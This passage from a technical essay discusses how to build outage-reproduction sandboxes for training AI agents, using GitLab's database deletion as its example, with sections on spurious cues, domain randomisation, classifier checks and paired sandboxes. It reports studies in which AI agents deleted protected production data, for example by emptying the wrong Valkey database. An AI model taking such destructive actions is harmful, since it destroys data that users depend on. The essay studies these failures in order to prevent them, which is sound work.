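The builder also has to vary the invented numbers. If the sandbox fails only at a write rate of exactly 12 MB/s, the failure depends on a number that nobody at GitLab reported. With the network limited to 5 MB/s, a write rate of 8 MB/s produces 4 GB of lag in about 22 minutes, and 20 MB/s produces it in about four and a half. The semaphore limit can vary too, as long as 8,000 connections fail and 2,000 work. These changes should alter the timing but not the order of events or the effect of each remedy.

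### A deliberately wrong build

A build could have two real servers and no bandwidth limit, with db2 keeping up with db1 throughout. When the spam starts, a monitoring script starts printing "4.1 GB behind". A few minutes later, it writes a line about a removed segment to db2's log. The script stops when somebody gives db2 a new data directory.

Emptying db2 and recopying its data passes the verifier, and doing nothing fails. If the builder reads the lag from the monitoring script, the build also passes the order test, because the spam, the lag and the error appear in the right sequence. It passes the baseline test as well, because the script reports no lag without the spam.

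The link test shows that the sandbox does not fail for the documented reason. The error still appears when `wal_keep_segments` is set to 500, even though db1 then keeps all the WAL files. The printed lag also stays at 4.1 GB when all writes are stopped, although a connected standby would catch up.

The rival test confirms the result with `pg_stat_wal_receiver`, a view that Paquier wrote for PostgreSQL 9.6. The view shows whether the standby is receiving the write-ahead log, how much it has received and when the last message from the primary arrived. In the wrong build, it shows db2 streaming normally. The server log is also suspicious, because a standby that can't find a segment retries every five seconds by default and would report the error repeatedly.

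### When the report's own cause is in dispute

All six tests depend on the causal chain in the report, and the report's author chose where that chain starts and what it includes. GitLab used the 5 Whys, a method of repeatedly asking for the cause of the previous answer. One series of questions explains why the site was down and ends with a troll who reported an employee. The other explains why recovery took so long and ends with the fact that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. Neither series mentions the silent copying tool, which the postmortem describes in its timeline. A builder who worked only from the 5 Whys would leave out the reason for the second deletion.

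The accounts also differ on what the engineer believed. In the postmortem, he suspected that earlier attempts had left files in db2's directory. In GitLab's first account, he thought the tool was failing because the directory existed, even though it was empty. Listing the directory on db2 would have disproved the first belief but not the second. The machines are the same under both beliefs, but a demonstration that includes the agent's reasoning has to use one of them.

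Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in complex systems, rejected the search for a root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that a serious accident requires several small failures to combine, none of them sufficient alone, and that people single one out from a social need to assign blame rather than a technical understanding of the failure. GitLab's outage fits this description, since its root cause could be a troll, an undocumented procedure or a backup that nobody owned, depending on where the investigation stops. Ordinary software bugs often lack a single location too. In *DistDebug-Bench*, the root cause spanned more than one block of code in 46% of 120 incidents.

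A builder can accept Cook's argument, because a sandbox needs only a stated causal chain that an experiment can break, not a root cause. The claim "db2 needs a new copy because db1 removed its log files" is testable whether or not the troll deserves the blame. The troll's part is much harder to test, because GitLab didn't publish how much of the load came from removing the employee's account. Any test of whether the spam alone would have been enough therefore depends on rates the builder invents.

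This reply doesn't answer Cook's other objection, that hindsight makes the events that led to an accident look more important than they did at the time. A sandbox that contains only the documented chain of events gives an agent a selection of clues that nobody had that evening. Such a sandbox could still pass all six tests, so the builder also needs to include unrelated disturbances like those in SREGym.

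Some causal chains have a gap that no test can fill. A sandbox with a limit of 400 semaphore sets reproduces GitLab's failed restart but not the months when 8,000 connections worked, so its chain has to start with the limit already too low. For Amazon's S3 outage, a builder could make one sandbox for each explanation of the full restart. Each could pass its own mechanism check, but that wouldn't show which explanation was correct.

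If a report gives the cause only as "a configuration problem", the builder has no specific step in the causal chain to remove to test whether the failure stops. The builder can still make a sandbox that matches the reported symptoms and gives agents useful practice, but has no basis for calling it a reproduction of that outage.

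## How much invented detail a training set can contain

A sandbox can pass every test and still consist mostly of invented detail. The tests check whether it reproduces the chain of causes in the outage report, but an agent also sees made-up host names, old notes and file dates. No published study appears to set a safe percentage of invented detail, and the cases suggest that a percentage would be the wrong measure.

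A language model supplied nearly nine in ten of the files in Terminal-Universe, and the agent trained on the result still got better at terminal work. Yang and colleagues taught an agent to make pointless searches with just one short label per question, because the label always appeared with questions where searching helped. How much detail is invented seems to matter less than whether an invented detail is paired with the right action.

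*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes the same idea for robots that learn from simulated pictures. A picture o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. If the correct answer y is independent of e, training encourages the model to ignore e. In an outage sandbox, x would include the hazard, e would include the invented host name, and y would be the right action. The independence condition doesn't limit how much of the picture can be irrelevant.

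### A host name that gives away the answer

Suppose a training set has 1,000 trajectories, and stopping is the right action in half of them. The gap-filling model's input shows that some of the outages ended in disaster, so the model tends to give the sandboxes for those outages production-sounding host names.

| Host name | Agent should stop | Agent should continue |
|---|---|---|
| `prod-db-01` | 450 | 50 |
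| Any other name | 50 | 450 |

Choosing between two equally likely actions takes 1 bit of information. An agent that has read only the host name can already choose correctly 90% of the time, and its remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The name alone therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed.

The builder can remove this information by having a program pick each host name at random, without access to the right action. `prod-db-01` then appears equally often in both columns, so an agent that reads it still has even odds of choosing the right action, and the name carries 0 bits. The program has to change the name everywhere it occurs, including logs, settings and shell history, or the sandbox will contain contradictions.

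Weak links may be tolerable. If the split were 70 to 30 instead of 90 to 10, the name would carry only 0.12 bits of information. The habit Yang and colleagues measured had almost vanished at that strength, though they tested only one cue in one run. But removing the link from new training data does not erase one the model learned earlier, so a model that already treats "prod" as a warning may keep doing so.

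### Coincidences among ten outages

An invented detail can also match the right action by pure chance. In this second illustration, a builder has ten outages, five that call for stopping and five that call for continuing. For each outage, a language model makes 500 independent yes-or-no inventions, such as whether the login message mentions maintenance, and the builder keeps them fixed. If each is equally likely to come out either way, the expected number that separate the two kinds of outage perfectly is

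500 × 2 × 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

The factor of 2 is there because a detail can be present in exactly the five stopping outages or in exactly the five others. So about one detail will predict the right action every time, even though nobody introduced any bias. About ten more will predict it in nine of the ten outages.

Recording 100 trajectories in each sandbox instead of ten doesn't help, because the same coincidence recurs in every trajectory. Each added outage halves the expected number of perfect coincidences, so an eleventh outage reduces it as much as removing half the inventions, or 250. With twenty outages, the expected number is about 0.001.

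Randomly choosing new invented details for each run also works. Over 1,000 runs, even the best predictor among 500 such details would typically match the right action only about 55% of the time. However, the builder can't change the documented details this way, because the sandbox would no longer reproduce the outage. If the only PostgreSQL outage in the set calls for stopping, the agent may learn to stop whenever it sees PostgreSQL.

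Researchers who study training environments agree that variety helps. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns when environments are too alike. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, although the second step added fewer environments.

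None of this shows that fewer coincidences caused the gains. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording more trajectories in one environment, adding tasks to it, and adding environments with different rules. It notes that new environments also bring new tasks and trajectories.

### Inventions that do harm without any link

A detail that is the same in every trajectory carries no information about the right action, but it can still teach an agent something false. Suppose every sandbox has a fake pg_basebackup that starts copying at once. The fake doesn't help the agent choose between stopping and continuing, but it does teach the agent that the tool never waits. On a real server, the agent may then mistake a few minutes of silence for a failure, as GitLab's engineer did.

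Language models often make this kind of error when they imitate software. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. Each model received the current state and the tool's code, then predicted the tool's reply and the new state. For calls that should change nothing, every model got the state right at least 97% of the time. For calls that should change one or two values, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the correct reply 80% of the time but the correct new state only 22% of the time. With three to six changes, the figures were 76.5% and 8.5%.

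An agent in such an environment would often get a plausible reply from a simulated system that was in the wrong state. The test was strict, because it required exact matches and the models ran without their reasoning modes. But deleting a directory or a volume is a state change, so the weakness affects the commands that matter most in an outage. Where the builder has to imitate a private service, ordinary code should make the state changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that keeps each environment's state in an SQLite database for this purpose.

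An invented detail can also change what happens even when it is consistent with the software. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small models tasks on nine database systems, in an invented shop with production and staging data. On Valkey, a fast in-memory database, they put the production data in database 0, where every connection starts. Agents that meant to empty staging often ran the command without switching databases first. This mistake accounted for 23 of the 57 trials in which protected Valkey data was lost.

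Two other choices had similar effects. MySQL normally logs changes, which can help rebuild lost data, but Kaya and colleagues loaded the data with logging off and purged the log before each trial, so the agent couldn't use it for recovery. They also put a spare copy of the orders table beside the original. In 215 of the 392 trials with losses across all the systems, the agent destroyed only that copy.

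Kaya and colleagues disclose all three effects, and they were measuring damage rather than training agents. In training, the Valkey layout might even teach a useful habit, since an agent should know which database it is using. But how often the agent met that hazard would depend on a number that the builder picked and no outage report had mentioned.

Random variation would expose a layout effect like this one, because the losses would drop whenever production was in another database. But variation can't repair a contradiction. If every fake copying tool starts immediately, a hundred of them are no better than one, so the builder needs the real program or a mechanism check.

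### Labelling the source of every detail

A builder has to know which details are invented in order to vary them. The gap-filling model should therefore label each detail as documented, implied or invented, and record the sentence or software behaviour that supports it and how far it may change. For GitLab's outage, PostgreSQL has to stay at version 9.6.0, but the semaphore limit and the write rate can vary within the ranges that still reproduce the failure.

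Terminal-Universe comes close to this, because Wu and colleagues could compare each workspace before and after completion to see what the model wrote. The labels would have to cover parts of files, though, because the model also finished incomplete files.

Labels record where a detail came from, but they don't show what an agent will learn from it. For example, the 4 GB of lag at GitLab is documented, but an agent could still learn to treat it as a spurious cue. Labels can also be wrong, for example if a model marks a guess as implied, so a person should check them. They must stay outside the sandbox so the agent can't read them.

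### Random variation, from robots to language models

Robotics researchers use the term "domain randomisation" for deliberate random variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They used only simulated pictures to train a program to locate objects on a table. They gave every surface a random colour or pattern, moved the lights and the camera, and added up to ten distracting objects, but kept the target's true size and shape. The pictures looked nothing like a real room, but the program located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using the program picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials.

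The researchers also measured which kinds of variation mattered. Accuracy fell considerably when they used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving out the distracting objects raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, while leaving out random noise had almost no effect. With 1,000 textures, training on 1,000 pictures worked about as well as training on 10,000. Similarly, more trajectories from the ten outages add little if the details stay the same.

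In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of language-model agents should adopt the technique. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried it in *AgentRobustBench* on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools. They replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones containing typos, reworded descriptions, look-alike tools and misleading names. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost with each kind of disturbance, compared with a model trained on the clean examples.

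| Disturbance in the test | After clean training | After varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading names and descriptions | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Errors when the tool runs | 31.5 | 23.1 |
| Look-alike tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Typing errors and rewording | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed at about 64%. The improvement on runtime errors is encouraging because the training examples contained no such errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the model retrying more persistently. Varied training did not help with look-alike tools, most of which shared a name with the right tool. That is a bad sign for outages like GitLab's, where production and staging each had a `db1`.

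Variation also helped most with the kind of detail that had been varied. Accuracy on misleading names was 30.3% when the training examples included such names, 23.0% when they included only the other disturbances, and 18.8% after clean training. A builder worried about host names should therefore vary host names rather than rely on varying other details.

Tasks with many steps provide further evidence. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one text-based environment and tested it in three others. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a remark that a wall was blue. After training in a simulated shop, the model's average success rate in the other environments fell from 18.0% to 13.3% without the added text, but only to 17.7% with it. After training in a simulated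 household, it fell from 23.5% to 16.8% without the text and to 17.9% with it. The irrelevant text mainly limited the decline, and adding too much made the training tasks too hard to learn.

Both experiments show that agents trained on varied material cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Neither planted a false cue and then removed it by variation, so they do not show that an agent will stop treating a host name as a reason to act. Variation is also limited to the details a builder has thought to list. If a language model writes old notes in a more anxious tone for dangerous sandboxes, a program that swaps host names will not change the tone.

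### Which cues to keep

Some details are evidence, and an agent should learn to use them. The prompt on GitLab's primary showed `db1`, so the engineer could tell he was on the primary if he knew which server that was. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* says that GitLab would rather make the current host obvious than block commands such as `rm`. GitLab's *Listing all issues related to Jan 31st outage to track their progress* marks the clearer prompt as done. A sandbox whose prompts showed a random host would teach an agent to ignore the detail that GitLab made clearer.

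| Detail | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt matches the connected machine | Keep | It helps the agent find its mistake |
| The server's reply about whether it is a standby | Keep | It settles which server is the primary |
| The message about a removed log file | Keep when the file is gone | It shows that the standby needs a new copy |
| PostgreSQL 9.6.0 | Keep in GitLab's sandbox | The silent wait depends on it |
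| How the hosts are named | Vary | Every company has its own system |
| Which of `db1` and `db2` is the primary | Vary | Servers can swap roles after a failure |
| The size of the lag | Vary | 4 GB may or may not call for a rebuild |
| A login message that says "be careful" | Vary | Many dangerous machines have no such message |

The useful evidence should stay true in every version while its wording changes. If the primary is called `db1` in one run, `db2` in the next and `orders-a` in another, the agent can still see from the prompt which machine it is on, but it has to find out that machine's role because the name no longer indicates it.

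### Whether variation destroys realism

Many real production servers have names that reveal their role, and a sensible engineer is more careful on a machine called `prod-db-01`. If such names meant nothing in training, the agent might lose a useful warning. Sandboxes with random names would also look less like a real company's servers.

Random variation doesn't require either of these things. The name has to be independent of the right action, but it can still depend on the machine's role. Suppose the right action is to stop in some sandboxes and to continue in others, and 80% of each group have a production server whose name reveals that it is in production. The name then gives no information about the right action, even though every machine called `prod` really is in production. This is also closer to real work, since most commands on a production server are routine.

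A small share of names should be uninformative or misleading, because real systems have some names like that. Zhou and colleagues found that when a tool's name conflicted with its description, models often followed the name and chose a tool whose description listed a higher cost. An agent with the same tendency might delete a production volume because it was named `test-data`. Too many such cases would teach the agent to distrust accurate names, and no study discussed here measures the right proportion.

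*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that robotics engineers usually build a close simulation and calibrate it against the physical system before they randomise anything. A sandbox builder can likewise reproduce the documented failure correctly first, then draw names, dates and user accounts from plausible ranges. Realism was not the main factor in the experiment with text-based environments either, since training on an abstract box-pushing puzzle preserved more skill at laboratory tasks than training in the simulated household did. But that experiment used only four environments, and Tobin and colleagues' wild textures are a poor model for shell sessions, because an agent that reads absurd host names may conclude that it is in a test.

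### Predicting the action from the inventions alone

A builder can look for cues that nobody thought of by training a simple classifier to predict the right action from the invented details alone. If it succeeds, those details contain information about the right action that they shouldn't. In the example with `prod-db-01`, the classifier would be right 90% of the time.

The method comes from research on language datasets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examined datasets in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A basic text classifier that saw only the second sentence got a significant share of the answers right, apparently because the people who wrote those sentences tended to word them differently for each answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) repeated the test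 on ten datasets and recommended it for every new dataset.

The classifier's score depends on how the builder splits the data. If trajectories from the same ten sandboxes are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score nearly 100% by memorising the fixed details that identify each sandbox. The agent could memorise them too, but the score doesn't show which detail to change. If the builder holds out whole outages, a high score suggests a pattern in what the gap-filling model invents, such as frequent use of `prod`. This split doesn't detect coincidences, because they don't recur in the held-out outages. With only ten outages, the score is also imprecise, since random guessing would get eight or more right about 5% of the time.

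A low score from a classifier that sees only part of each example doesn't mean that the data are clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that a classifier given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although that noun would be of little use to a person. With the noun, the classifier solved 15% of the examples it had failed without it, which researchers would normally have counted as free of cues that give away the answer.

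In an outage sandbox, the agent might need to stop when `db1` has a warning message or `db2` has none, and continue in the other two cases. The name and message together predict the action perfectly, but not from either one alone can it be predicted. A classifier that weighs each detail separately would miss this pattern, as would one that is given only the invented details, if the message is invented and the name is documented.

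A high score also doesn't show that an agent learned to use the detail, because the classifier measures only what the training data would let an agent learn, and a model may not use an available cue. The title of *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about language models. To find out what the agent did learn, the builder has to test it with and without the detail, as Yang and colleagues did.

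### Paired sandboxes

Building sandboxes in pairs can keep both documented and invented details from predicting the correct action. In one GitLab sandbox, the agent's terminal is connected to the primary, so the agent should stop before clearing the data directory. In the other, the terminal is connected to the standby, whose data directory does need clearing. The release, the spam, the lag and the old notes are the same in both. Because each shared detail appears once with each action, it gives no information about which action is correct, even if it never changes. Ten outages built this way provide ten examples of stopping and ten of continuing, so no shared detail can distinguish the two groups by coincidence.

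Whatever differs between the two versions then contains all the information about the action, so the builder has to make sure that the difference is the hazard. An artificial dataset by Feng and colleagues shows the risk. They copied each example three times, once for each possible answer, and replaced the first sentence with the answer itself. The second sentence became useless for predicting the answer, as intended, but anyone who read the first could get every answer right without understanding anything.

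The same thing could happen if a builder made the safe sandbox by editing the dangerous one and the edit left a newer date on one file, since the agent could learn to look at the date. Generating both versions from one script with a single changed setting reduces this risk. Some other differences are unavoidable and should stay. For example, db1's disk will be fuller if it keeps enough old log files for the standby to catch up.

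Pairs take a lot of work to build because each version needs its own mechanism check. Some outages also have no natural safe version. No direct evidence shows that pairs work in training. Yang and colleagues used pairs of questions only to measure the habit after an agent had learned it.

### Tests on real machines

The classifier and the paired tests use the builder's own sandboxes, so they can't reveal an error that all of those sandboxes share. Tobin and colleagues' program had an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures but about 1.5 cm on real ones. If they had tested it only in simulation, they would have thought it at least three times as accurate as it was.

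For outages, a company could give the trained agent routine work on real servers with restricted permissions and count how often it checks which server it is on before proposing a change. After making a verified backup, the company could also have the agent repair a real standby server that carries no traffic. Both tests include real host names, years of logs and details that no model invented to fill gaps.

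The safest tests remove much of the danger that should prompt an agent to check, so an agent that is careless in them might still be careful when it matters, or the reverse. There are also few such tests. Even if an agent makes no dangerous mistake in 60 independent tests, its true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. That is far too high on a server where one mistake can erase the database, and lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure.
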